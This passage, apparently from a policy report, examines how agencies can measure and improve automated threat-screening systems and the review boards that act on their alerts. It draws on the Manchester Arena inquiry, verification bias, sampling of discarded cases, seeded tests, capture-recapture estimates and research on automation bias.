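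A higher cut-off drops threats selectively, and those just below it may include some of the most careful plotters. *Cutting the Fuse* explains that tools which rank alerts by measures such as how often an event occurs are poor at detecting intruders who use a system's own legitimate commands, because their activity looks normal. A traveller planning an attack could also look normal by booking a return ticket by card two months ahead. An agency therefore shouldn't assume that a person with a low score is an amateur.

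### Waiting for a meeting

If a board meets monthly and cases arrive evenly, a case waits 15 days on average and up to 30. Weekly meetings cut the average to three or four days and the maximum to seven. These figures assume the board clears its list at every meeting. If 600 cases arrive in a year and the board can hear only 500, it ends the year with 100 unheard cases, and a new case then waits about 73 days.

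Even a board with exactly enough time for its average caseload will tend to fall behind. If it can review ten cases a week, it will have five left over after a week with 15, and it cannot save the spare time from a week with five. Planning for 15 minutes a case instead of 18 would keep a sixth of the board's time free for busy weeks.

Some cases can't wait even a week, so a board also needs an urgent route. For example, staff could call duty members from two agencies at any hour, and the full board could review their decision at its next meeting. Filling one duty post round the clock takes about five full-time people. The duty members would have less time and fewer files than the board, so they would be more likely to follow the score, and they would often be deciding on an arrest.

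Urgent cases also take time from the others. If a fifth of the 500 cases went through the urgent route and each needed half an hour of the board's time, the remaining 400 would get 15 minutes each. And if staff learn that urgent cases are heard first, they will probably mark more of them as urgent. The board should count how many of the cases marked urgent couldn't have waited.

MI5 twice suspended its investigation of Khuram Butt, who later led the London Bridge attack of June 2017, because more urgent investigations needed the staff. *The 2017 Attacks* concluded that the second suspension probably made no direct difference to Butt's ability to attack. The committee had found a similar problem in an earlier case, when MI5 took eight months to start investigating one of the men who went on to murder the soldier Lee Rigby in 2013, and did nothing for five of those months. It had recommended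 deadlines for low-priority cases. A board could likewise set a maximum wait for every case.

### The Manchester Arena attack

In 2017 MI5 had about 3,000 people under active investigation and more than 20,000 "closed subjects of interest", people it had investigated and no longer considered a threat. Salman Abedi was one of the closed subjects. MI5 had investigated him in 2014 because it thought he might be a man seen acting suspiciously with a suspect. It found that he was not that man and closed his case as low risk. In October 2015 it reopened the case over a supposed contact with an Islamic State figure in Libya, but closed it the same day after finding that the contact was indirect.

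MI5 used an automated process called CLEMATIS to search for closed subjects who might have become active again. On 3 March 2017 it flagged Abedi, whose circumstances matched one of its preset triggers. After further checks, the team decided on 8 May that MI5 should consider him for low-level enquiries. It put him on the agenda of a meeting scheduled for 31 May. On 22 May Abedi set off a bomb at the end of a concert at Manchester Arena, killing 22 people and himself.

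The software had greatly reduced the number of closed subjects to consider. *Attacks in London and Manchester* (Anderson, 2017), an independent assessment of reviews by MI5 and the police, describes Abedi as one of "a small number" picked out for further examination. The BBC's *Manchester Arena attack 'could have been stopped'* puts the number at a few dozen, or very roughly one closed subject in 500. Saunders writes that CLEMATIS flagged "a significant number" on 3 March, a phrase that may refer to an earlier stage of the sorting.

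The meeting would have taken place 89 days after the system flagged Abedi, and the team did not recommend him for it until day 66. A weekly meeting could have considered him by 15 May, while he was still in Libya, but it would not have shortened the first 66 days. To know how long its cases wait, a board should count from the day the system flags them.

Two official inquiries disagreed about whether this delay mattered. *The 2017 Attacks* found that MI5's systems had moved too slowly and that an earlier referral might have put Abedi under investigation before the attack. Saunders, who later questioned MI5 officers in closed hearings, saw no reason to believe that a faster process would have prevented the attack, and wrote that this "was not a missed opportunity". An MI5 witness had told the inquiry that a referral was by no means certain, and that the enquiries would have started with information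 MI5 already had and so offered only a "fresh pair of eyes".

A board with police members might have had slightly more information. The police held messages between Abedi and Abdalraouf Abdallah, a man later convicted of terrorism offences. Saunders found that the messages had probably never reached MI5, but thought they were unlikely to have changed its view of Abedi much. The 31 May meeting is a clear example of a case waiting too long, but the evidence that the delay led to deaths is weak.

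A different delay may have mattered more. In the months before the attack, MI5 received two pieces of intelligence about Abedi, separately from CLEMATIS, and did not reopen his case. Its internal review concluded that reopening the case would probably not have stopped the plot. Anderson neither endorsed nor rejected that conclusion, and stressed how uncertain any such judgement must be.

Saunders was more critical. The officer who first assessed the second piece of intelligence thought it might point to a pressing threat, but didn't discuss it with colleagues straight away or write a report that day. MI5 therefore missed the chance to take an investigative step that might have led it to follow Abedi from the airport to the car where he had stored his explosives. Saunders called this a significant missed opportunity, though he couldn't say whether the step would have prevented the attack.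 MI5 staff disagreed about the intelligence. According to The Independent's *Manchester Arena inquiry maintains secrecy over two pieces of intelligence MI5 had*, one officer would have had Abedi stopped and questioned when he flew to Libya that April, while a senior witness saw no sign of a pressing threat. Staff should therefore also have an urgent route for a case that worries them but has no score.

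Anderson warns against concluding from completed attacks alone that MI5 should have examined many more closed subjects. The authorities had foiled 20 Islamist plots in the previous four years. In the overwhelming majority, the plotters were already under active investigation, which was generally how MI5 and the police discovered their plans. Any officers moved to closed cases would have had to come from work like this. In 2019 Anderson noted that new data tools could produce large numbers of leads on closed subjects, which people would have to sort. He repeated his earlier view that it was "something of an imponderable" whether the extra leads would justify taking staff from other work.

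## Checking what the system leaves out

To judge whether more staff or a lower cut-off would be worth the money, an agency needs to know roughly how many real threats its system drops. The board's own cases can't show this because the system sent up every threat the board has confirmed. An agency that calculated its detection rate from confirmed cases would get 100%, not the true 60%.

### Why the board's results look too good

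Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the prostate-specific antigen (PSA) blood test. A biopsy shows whether a man has prostate cancer, but doctors recommend one only if his PSA is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so they learn little about cancers in men below it. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, checking only the positive results makes a test look more sensitive than it is. It also makes the test look worse at clearing healthy people, because most of the people it rightly cleared are left out of the count.

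One large prostate cancer trial followed nearly 19,000 men for seven years and then offered all of them a biopsy, including those whose test results fell below the screening threshold. According to *Getting It Right*, more than half of the men in the placebo group who were found to have cancer had normal PSA tests and physical examinations throughout the trial. *Kallikreins as Biomarkers for Prostate Cancer* adds that about 15% of men with a normal examination and a PSA below 4 may have cancer.

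Some of those tumours would never have harmed anyone, because prostate cancers range from aggressive to almost static. An agency that reads its discarded cases will have similar difficulty telling real threats from angry messages and odd journeys that would have come to nothing. It should write down what counts as a real threat before anyone starts reading.

The same bias has affected studies of police work. American officers use physical checks to judge whether someone has taken drugs. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* found that two of the three studies had run laboratory tests only on people the officers had already judged to be on drugs. Anyone the officers had wrongly cleared was never tested, so the method seemed to miss fewer drug users than it really did.

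Machine learning researchers usually call this problem selective labels, where a label is the known outcome of a case. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes a hotline for child abuse reports, where the outcome is known only if a call handler decided that the report deserved a closer look. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) treats selective labels and verification bias as closely related problems, and both apply to a threat board.

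Statistical corrections need some information from below the cut-off. For example, if doctors have biopsied a few men with low PSA, a statistician can scale up the result to all such men. In the PSA paper's simulations, such corrections were inadequate when the test missed few cases, as is usual in threat detection. If staff read 300 of the 9,580 alerts that the hypothetical system didn't send, each threat they find represents about 32 among all the unsent alerts, so finding one more or one fewer would change the agency's view of its system.

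If nobody checks records below the cut-off, the board is in a worse position. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that the standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything that influenced the earlier decisions. They suggest filling some of the gaps with expert judgement where experts consistently agree. That might work for a hotline, where a person has heard every call, but it can't help with ten million records that only software has processed.

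### How retraining repeats the blind spot

Vendors often retrain a system on the board's past confirmations and rejections to improve it, but the new model can still miss the same kinds of attacker. Suppose the system gives low scores to attackers who book return tickets by card two months ahead. None of them reaches the board, so the board confirms none, and the retraining data provides no basis for scoring them higher. Meanwhile, the model gets better at recognising the last-minute cash buyers it could already find. Precision goes up, and the board may well conclude that the system has improved all round.

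*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models such a loop mathematically, with two areas and one police officer. Each day the officer goes to one of the areas, chosen at random in proportion to the crime already on record there, and adds any crime found to the record. If the chance of finding a crime is 10% in one area and 11% in the other, the officer eventually spends almost every day in the second, because each visit that finds a crime makes another visit to the same area more likely.

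Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not the officer is there. Under a formula from Ensign and colleagues, if reports and patrol finds have equal weight in the record, the quieter area gets 46.4% of the visits in the long run, close to its fair share of 47.6%. Without the reports it would get none. The reports remove nearly all of the distortion in this example, but more remains when the crime rates are further apart. The model assumes that residents report crime accurately in both areas. A threat agency can't count on such reports, since few people know about a secret plot.

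A fraud department faces a similar loop, because it learns whether a claim was honest only by investigating it. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that always investigates the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud. In 50 runs of 1,000 investigations each, the insurer kept choosing the same kind of claim, and its estimates of what makes a claim suspicious settled on wrong values. When it drew claims at random, with suspicious claims more likely to be drawn, the estimates settled on the correct values. The model was very simple, with two claim characteristics. Revelas and colleagues point out that testing the idea on real data would require a set of randomly investigated claims.

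The clearest measurement comes from accounting. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, studied software that ranks the entries in a company's books so that auditors can check the strangest ones. They fed the review results back into one model, using a synthetic set of books with eight kinds of anomaly. The number of anomalies it found per 100 reviews rose from 40.0 to 68.3, but the number of different kinds it found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0. A board that looked only at its hit rate would see a large improvement and would not notice that the model still missed five of the eight kinds.

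Ndichu and colleagues found no formal, auditable way to feed security analysts' verdicts back into alert systems without creating blind spots, including some that attackers could control. For instance, an attacker who knew that a board always clears hospital couriers could pose as one until the system, retrained on the board's verdicts, stopped flagging couriers. At the least, an agency should add some randomly chosen cases from below the cut-off to the training data and test each new model on cases that the old one did not select.

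### Reading a sample of the discards

The most direct check is for people to read a sample of what the system discarded. Lawyers do this in large lawsuits, where each side has to hand over its relevant documents. Software ranks the documents, and reviewers work down from the top until they rarely find anything relevant. They then read a random sample of the remaining documents to estimate how many relevant ones the search missed, which they call an elusion test. *There is no one size fits all sample size*, published by ACEDS, an association of specialists in such searches, recommends the test partly because relevant documents can be so rare that sampling the whole collection takes too much reading.

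A threat agency can copy the procedure. A program, not a person, should draw the sample. It should draw separately from the unsent alerts and the unflagged records because threats are far more common among the alerts. Analysts then read each case with the same files that the board would have. Analysts who expect to find nothing may read carelessly, so they shouldn't see the score, and their cases should include some that the system did send to the board. An analyst who finds a real threat sends it straight to the board.

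Careless sampling can make the results unreliable. *Customs and INS* (2001), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, examined two programmes that compared random inspections of travellers with targeted ones. Inspectors did not always follow the rules for choosing people at random or search as thoroughly as required. GAO warned that the resulting figures might not reliably show how many travellers were breaking the law.

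Suppose analysts read 300 of the unsent alerts and find nothing. It would be wrong to conclude that the pile holds no threats. The rule of three, a shortcut from medical statistics, puts an upper limit on what they could have missed. If a share p of the pile were real threats, the chance of finding none in n readings would be about (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. So with no finds in n cases, the 95% upper limit on the rate is

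3 ÷ n.

If reviewers read 300 of the 9,580 unsent alerts and find no threats, up to 1% of the unsent alerts, or about 96, could still be threats. The true number is 20, and a sample of 300 would miss all of them slightly more than half the time. Finding no threats in the sample is therefore weak evidence that the system works.

The limit also assumes that analysts recognise every real threat they read. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which applies the rule to the side effects of drugs, advises checking how thorough the search was when the count is zero. If analysts recognise only half of the real threats, the limit doubles to about 192.

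The table shows how much reading a sample of discarded records requires in different parts of the hypothetical system, assuming that each record takes ten minutes and that readers recognise every threat.

| Where the sample comes from | Records | Real threats | Records per threat | Readings for a 95% chance of at least one find | Hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Alerts ranked 501 to 2,000 | 1,500 | 12 | 125 | 330 | 55 |
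| Alerts ranked 2,001 to 10,080 | 8,080 | 8 | 1,010 | 2,520 | 420 |
| Records not flagged | 9,989,920 | 20 | about 500,000 | about 1,400,000 | about 230,000 |

This is practical for the unsent alerts. Reading a random 3,000 of the 9,580 would take 500 hours, about a third of one person's working year. If the analysts found six threats, the agency could estimate that all 9,580 contained about 19, with a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 37. That estimate is imprecise, but it would show whether the board is missing a handful of threats or hundreds. Since one person could read all the unsent alerts in about a year, an agency could do so once, when the system is new, and use samples afterwards.

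Random sampling is an impractical way to find threats among the unflagged records. If about ten million records contain 20 threats, the rule of three implies that reviewers would have to read 1.5 million of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The exact figure, shown in the table, is slightly lower because nobody reads the same record twice. The agency would need around 140 full-time readers, who might find only one threat. A sample of a few thousand unflagged records can still reveal a gross failure, such as a broken data feed that has hidden one threat in every 500 records, but it can't measure the ordinary rate of misses.

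### What banks found below the line

Banks have to report suspicious payments to the authorities, and they use software to pick out payments to investigate. To test the software's cut-off, staff look at cases just under it, a method called below-the-line testing. HKMA's *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), a review by Hong Kong's banking regulator, lists this among banks' common methods of setting cut-offs. One bank in the review lets a model close low-risk alerts automatically, has staff check a sample of them, and tracks the percentage closed by mistake. A threat agency could include the same measure in the board's annual report.

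The best-documented case of below-the-line testing comes from U.S. Bank, one of the largest American banks. It limited the number of alerts its software could produce, and staff regularly tested samples from just below the limits. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), a decision by the US Treasury's financial crime agency, the staff concluded in November 2011 that an average of 50% of the transactions they had tested over the past year should have led to a report. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank, which had only about 30 investigators, stopped the tests in April 2012 instead.

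When the bank later reviewed part of the period, it filed more than 2,000 late reports on transactions worth over $700 million. More than 1,500 of those reports concerned activity that the alert limits and related rules had hidden. The authorities fined the bank $185 million, and FinCEN later penalised one of its officials personally. Two of the official's staff had told him that the limits made the system inadequate.

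Activity has to meet a much lower standard to be reported as suspicious than to count as a real threat, so no threat agency should expect to find anything like 50%. The bank did the testing well, but it failed because the managers who received the results would also have had to pay for more investigators. A threat agency should send the results of its discard sample to someone outside the unit that runs the system. It should also decide in advance what result would make it move the cut-off or hire more analysts, because otherwise it will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

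### Cases that people dropped

Sampling only what the software discarded misses threats that people discarded. In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, the lawyer Douglas Forrest gives the example of a search through five million documents. Reviewers marked 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and left four million unread. A sample suggested that the unread pile held 80,000 relevant documents, so the search seemed to have found 76% of all relevant documents (250,000 ÷ 330,000). Samples from the other two piles showed that reviewers had wrongly marked 25,000 documents as relevant and wrongly rejected 300,000 relevant ones. The search had actually found 37% (225,000 ÷ 605,000).

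That example is invented, but Forrest also cites a real comparison from June 2026 by the law firm Redgrave. One search appeared to have found 100% of the relevant documents, because a sample of the unread pile contained none. An expert who read a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing how the search had classified each document, put the figure at 64%. The reviewers had rejected relevant documents, and the software had learned to repeat their mistakes. In two large American lawsuits, one over Uber and one over the price of insulin, judges have refused to accept a sample of the unread pile as the only check.

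The same gap can occur in threat detection wherever staff screen alerts before the board meets. If they drop 100 alerts a month as obvious mistakes, those cases aren't counted as discarded by the software or rejected by the board, so neither set of statistics would include a real threat among them. An agency should list every point at which a case can leave the process and sample cases from each.

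### Planting test cases

Reading records at random can't measure how many threats the system misses among ten million, so an agency can insert test threats and see whether the system flags them. Testers add these seeded cases where real records enter the system, for example by creating bookings in an airline feed or writing conversations from test accounts on a chat service. Giving the board a finished case file would test its members instead of the software.

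If 30 of 50 seeded cases get past the cut-off, the system's estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 72%. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either way would take some 370 cases, but 50 are enough to expose a system that catches only 10% of threats. They also show at which stage the system misses cases. If it flags 40 of the 50 and only 30 get past the cut-off, it misses ten because their scores are too low to raise an alert and another ten because of the cut-off. The agency can fix the second problem without buying new software.

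Most of the work is writing the test cases. A fictional traveller with no past bookings may look suspicious for that reason alone, so testers do better to alter old records of real plots than to invent people. The vendor mustn't know the cases in advance. Staff also have to remove the test cases after the system ranks them, or 30 fictional people will push 30 real cases off the board's list of 500, and police may search for someone who doesn't exist.

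The detection rate in a seeded test depends on the mix of cases. Suppose 25 of the 50 cases imitate past plots and 25 use new methods, and the system catches 24 of the first group but only six of the second. The overall rate is 60%, but if most real attackers now use the new methods, the system catches only about a quarter of those attackers. The test also can't measure how well the system detects methods that nobody on the test team has thought of.

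Gronewald and colleagues show that an overall figure can be badly misleading. They planted five kinds of anomaly in a real company's books, which had about 280,000 entries. Three of their models each ranked an average of 98 planted anomalies in the top 100 entries, but about 96 or more of those were of one kind, entries that used an account nobody had used before. Another model found only a third as many anomalies, but they were of several kinds.

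They therefore recommend reporting results separately for each kind of anomaly, along with the rank at which each kind first appears. On the synthetic books, the model with the most hits in the top 1,000 entries did not reach one kind of anomaly until rank 4,641. Two less precise models reached all eight kinds within 1,386 entries. A board that reads only the top 500 cases would miss any kind of threat that first appears at rank 4,641, however good the system's average. For rare and serious threats, an agency might reasonably choose a model with a lower hit rate that misses fewer kinds of threat.

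Agencies also have to analyze test results together, because one failed test may be bad luck and only a combined analysis can show whether the same weakness keeps coming up. GAO's *Land Ports of Entry* (2019) describes covert tests at US land borders, such as trying to get past officers with false documents or checking whether dogs find hidden contraband. The border agency had combined the results of the document tests into overall assessments in some years, but it had never done so for the dog tests in the six years it had run them.

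### Comparing the system with other leads

Agencies also find threats without the system, through informants, tips from the public or ordinary police work. These leads can be compared with the system's alerts, and they are valuable because they don't depend on anyone having imagined the threat beforehand. Ecologists use a similar comparison to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many cases of a disease have gone unreported.

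Suppose follow-up shows that 60 of the cases the hypothetical system sent up in a year were real threats. Over the same year the agencies found 20 threats through their own sources, and 12 people are on both lists. The system sent up 12 of the agencies' 20, or 60%. If it does equally well on all threats, its 60 are 60% of the total, so

total = 60 × 20 ÷ 12 = 100.

The two lists together contain 68 different people (60 + 20 − 12), which leaves 32 threats that nobody found. For small numbers, researchers prefer a slightly corrected version, which *Hepatitis A surveillance* sets out:

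total = (first list + 1) × (second list + 1) ÷ (overlap + 1) − 1.

This gives about 98, with a 95% interval of roughly 69 to 126. The calculation takes almost no work, but the agencies have to agree on what counts as a threat and be able to match people across their files.

The estimate is right only if the two lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change a threat's chance of being on the other. Among security agencies this is rarely true. If the police and the software both rely on the same watch list, people on it will tend to turn up on both lists. If this raises the overlap from 12 to 16, the estimated total falls to 75 (60 × 20 ÷ 16), and the system seems to send up 80% of threats. The agency would believe that the system misses 15 threats a year when it misses 40.

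Public health researchers often meet the same problem. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* gives an example from Norway. When the police and the labour inspectorate hear about a death at work, the doctor who examines the body probably learns of it from them and records it as a work accident too. *Legionnaires' disease*, a Belgian study of how many cases doctors report, warns that a link between its two sources would make reporting look more complete than it was.

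A third list can help. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using three or more sources because researchers need at least one extra source to test whether two others are independent. The choice of lists can also change the estimate considerably. In *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity*, researchers estimated the number of breast cancer cases from each pair of three sources and got 766, 814 and 958. After finding that two of the sources were linked, they combined those two and got about 803.

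A board can make its lists more independent by having each agency record when and how it got a lead before it sees the system's alerts. Leads that began with an alert have to come off the agencies' list. Better records can't fix a blind spot that every source shares, though. A lone attacker who confides in nobody and books an ordinary ticket may have no chance of appearing on any list, and the estimate won't include that person. The estimate is therefore safest read as a minimum. If capture-recapture gives an estimate of 40 missed threats, the true number may well be higher, unless the agencies have been looking mainly where the system doesn't, which pushes the estimate up.

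An agency with few leads of its own can run a second detector alongside the first. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) describes a company that tested a new model for five months alongside its existing rules. Investigators read 173 of the model's alerts and found 23 real cases, 19 of which the rules' high-priority queue had missed. The second detector has to work differently from the first, because if both learned from the same board's past decisions, they will probably miss the same people.

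### The privacy objection

Reviewing a discard sample means that an official reads about people nobody suspects. If the records are private messages, the official may learn about someone's illness or affair, and that person will probably never know. An agency could also abuse the method by running searches it has no grounds for and calling them quality checks.

This objection is strongest against sampling the unflagged records, where analysts would have to read about 500,000 strangers' files to find one threat. That seems hard for an agency to justify. Seeded cases intrude on nobody, so they should be the main test there. For the alerts just below the cut-off, analysts need to read only about 125 records per threat, and the system has already marked each of those people as a possible threat. Reading their records is still an intrusion, but it isn't very different from the board's review of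 the 440 harmless people above the cut-off.

Sampling only near the cut-off can show that it is slightly too high, but it won't reveal a kind of threat that the system scores near zero. An agency could take most of its sample from just below the cut-off and a small part from further down the list, accepting that the second part will rarely contain a threat.

Redaction reduces the harm of each reading. Software can remove names, addresses and faces before an analyst opens the file, and a second official can restore them only if the analyst gives a reason. This works fairly well for travel bookings, where the route and payment matter more than the name. It works less well for messages, which often identify people through what they describe, and it can remove the evidence when the only suspicious fact is who is travelling with whom. The agency should also forbid using the sample against people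 for lesser matters, such as unpaid fines or cannabis possession, because routinely passing these on would prove the critics of the quality check right.

The least intrusive method is to wait until a threat comes to light and then look up how the system scored the person involved. Staff can do this after an attack, a foiled plot or a conviction, and they read only the records of people already under investigation. If the system had flagged 12 of the last 20 such people, its estimated detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% interval of about 39% to 78%. But 20 cases may take years to collect, while the system changes every few months, and the agency may have deleted the records by then. It could keep a coded identifier and a score for each person after deleting the rest, but these would still be personal data about millions of travellers and would need their own legal basis. This method also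 misses any threat that never comes to light, and it can't prevent the attacks that prompt a review.

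## Reading a case when the system has already judged it

Every case reaches the board with the system's judgement attached. Members may see a score or a written summary, or know only that the system flagged the case, and any of these can affect how they read the rest of the file. The hypothetical board correctly rejects 352 harmless cases and wrongly confirms 88. If seeing a score led members to confirm half of the 352, the board would wrongly confirm 264 harmless cases, three times as many.

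A score that makes members more willing to confirm alerts may also stop them from rejecting some real threats. If the board would otherwise reject six real threats and the score prevented three of those rejections, the agencies would act on three more threats and 176 more harmless people. The board would be applying a lower standard for confirming alerts, though nobody had decided to lower it.

### How a score affects judgement

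Suppose a member opens the file of a traveller with a score of 94 out of 100. The summary mentions a last-minute cash ticket on a smuggling route. The score acts as what psychologists call an anchor, a starting point from which people tend to adjust too little. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, cite an experiment in which people rated two faces as more alike when a system had supposedly declared them a match, even though the experimenters had assigned the verdicts at random.

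The starting point then guides what the member looks for. Someone who already suspects smuggling will notice that the traveller packed lightly for a long trip and may skim past a letter from her employer that explains the hurry. A summary makes this worse if it lists only the facts that raised the score.

The member may also count those facts twice. In the hypothetical system, 25 of the 100 highest-ranked cases are real threats, so a member who knows a case is among them should start from a 25% chance that it is real. The cash ticket helped put the case there, so reading about it should not change that estimate. A member who treats the ticket as new evidence and triples the odds will arrive at 50%.

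A high score also makes confirming a case feel safer than rejecting it. A member who confirms a case against a harmless traveller can blame the system, but one who rejects a real threat with a score of 94 has to answer for it alone. Accountability seems to help. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites earlier research that found less automation bias among people who had to account for their decisions.

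Members should still take the system's ranking into account. About 9% of the cases ranked 101 to 500 are real, compared with 25% of the top 100, and a member who knows this will judge better than one who doesn't. Reliance is reasonable when members give the score the weight its record justifies and let other evidence outweigh it. It becomes automation bias when they confirm a case that they should have cleared based on the rest of the file. Counting how often people agree with a system can't distinguish reasonable reliance from automation bias, so a useful experiment has to include cases where the system is wrong.

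### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran such an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. They preregistered it, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance.

Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds, after giving a first answer, they received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

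Participants changed 23% of the answers on which they received advice, but that figure understates how much the advice influenced them. There were only two possible answers and the advice was right or wrong at random, so it must have agreed with about half of the first answers. Few people would change an answer that an adviser had just supported, so participants probably changed nearly half of the answers that the advice contradicted.

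Much of this may have been sensible, since participants identified an average of only 2.65 aircraft out of five in the practice rounds, little better than guessing. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. A board member with a police file open has far better grounds for an opinion than someone who saw part of an aircraft for seven seconds. The experiment shows that advice can change the answers of people who are unsure, but the 23% is not an estimate of what a board would do.

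Horowitz and Kahn also measured how much participants knew about AI and how often they had used it. Participants with the least background had a 20% chance of switching after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% among those with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. The last figure is based on few people, since only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

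The pattern suggests that a little knowledge may make people overconfident in AI. So an hour's briefing, which an agency might give to meet the AI Act's awareness duty, could be too little. But the researchers didn't train anyone, and people who know a lot about AI may differ in other ways.

### When people stop checking

Psychologists call it complacency when people check an automated system too rarely to catch its failures. Research reviewed in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) found that complacency is more likely when the system is highly reliable, and that it affects experts as well as novices. In one experiment, people doing several tasks at once were most complacent when the automation's reliability was high and constant, but reliability made no difference when monitoring was their only task.

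Eye-tracking studies found that people who missed failures had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated process. Moving that display to the centre didn't solve the problem, probably because people can look at something while thinking about another task. If a system fails once in a thousand times and other work is urgent, it may even be rational to focus on the other work. Constant checking would waste effort, but someone who doesn't check will miss the one failure.

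By this standard a threat board has little excuse for complacency, since 88% of its cases are false alerts. But its members may not know that. When the police search someone and find nothing, the board may never hear about it, or may conclude that the person hid the evidence. Members who hear only about the successes could come to trust the system as if it were nearly always right. Reading conditions also matter, because a member who reads files between phone calls is working much more like the people in the multitasking experiment than one who has set aside a morning.

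An organisation can also build too much trust into its routines. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. The error went uncorrected partly because the established practice was to default to the automated settings.

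CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* contrasts the Army's approach with that of the US Navy, which gave its crews closer control of Aegis, a ship-based system that can also fire automatically. Even with that control, the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board in 1988. The official investigation found that the ship's system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported it was descending.

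A few accidents can't show which service had the safer practice, but they suggest that a board should pay attention to its default. If members run out of time on a case, it should stay undecided until they can discuss it, and no agency should treat their silence as approval.

### When threats are rare

People who search for something rare often miss it when it appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment that first measured it in visual search. When the experimenters cut the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of the targets, up from 7%.

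Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a similar effect among radiologists. Over nine months they inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work, where about 1% of the cases then showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. The second reading took place in a laboratory, where no patient's treatment depended on it, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

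The low-prevalence effect comes mainly from a change in how much evidence people demand before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no consistent change in people's ability to tell targets from harmless items. The amount of evidence people demanded shifted more when they learned after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because they kept seeing how rare targets were. Few workplaces give such feedback, so laboratory experiments may overstate the problem.

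Filtering makes threats more common among the board's cases than among the unsent alerts. Of the board's cases, 12% are real threats, while an analyst reading a random sample of the unsent alerts would find about one threat in every 480. The low-prevalence effect should therefore be weaker on the board than among the analysts, although 12% is still low. Mueller and colleagues cite a face-matching experiment in which people missed nearly half of the mismatched pairs when 10% of the pairs were mismatched, compared with a quarter when half were.

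Members are more likely to reject a case when real threats are rare, and more likely to confirm it when they trust the system. A better filter raises the share of real threats among the cases they see, which makes them less inclined to reject, and it may also increase their trust. The bias towards rejection can even reverse when targets become very common. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, reports that people then make more false alarms and miss fewer targets. A board that sees mostly real threats may therefore find it harder to recognise a harmless person.

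*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn, and Wolfe found that most attempted remedies failed. A short burst of practice with frequent targets and feedback on each answer did seem to help, and some evidence suggests it also works for airport screeners. An agency could start each session of discard reading with a few seeded cases and give the answers immediately.

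### A better filter leaves harder cases

Software that ranks cases well also picks out the harmless people who look most like threats. Research on face recognition shows how hard such cases can be to judge. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) used real Australian passport photos in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. For each applicant, commercial software searched a database of more than a million photos and returned the eight most similar faces. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older photo of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to find the match or decide that there wasn't one.

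Passport officers who used this software every day were right 48% of the time, the same as people with no training. Seven specialist examiners reached 69%. Years of service made no difference, and individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. Practice alone evidently doesn't teach people to do this well. The examiners' advantage might come from training, discussing cases with other specialists or natural talent, and the experiment couldn't separate these. An agency can still use the result by testing candidates for the board on old cases instead of choosing them by seniority.

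*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested how the software's threshold affects the people who check its matches. The study showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of similar faces, most of which were false matches by one of four commercial algorithms. The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches that only a lenient threshold would let through, and 21% of those that passed a threshold about 100 times stricter. The rate rose because the faces that passed the stricter threshold were more alike. Automation bias can't explain the increase, because nobody told the volunteers what the software had decided.

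The stricter threshold still prevents more false matches overall. It lets about a hundredth as many through to reviewers, who accept two and a half times as large a share of them, so roughly a fortieth as many errors remain. But an agency would be wrong to assume that its reviewers would keep catching more than 90% of false matches.

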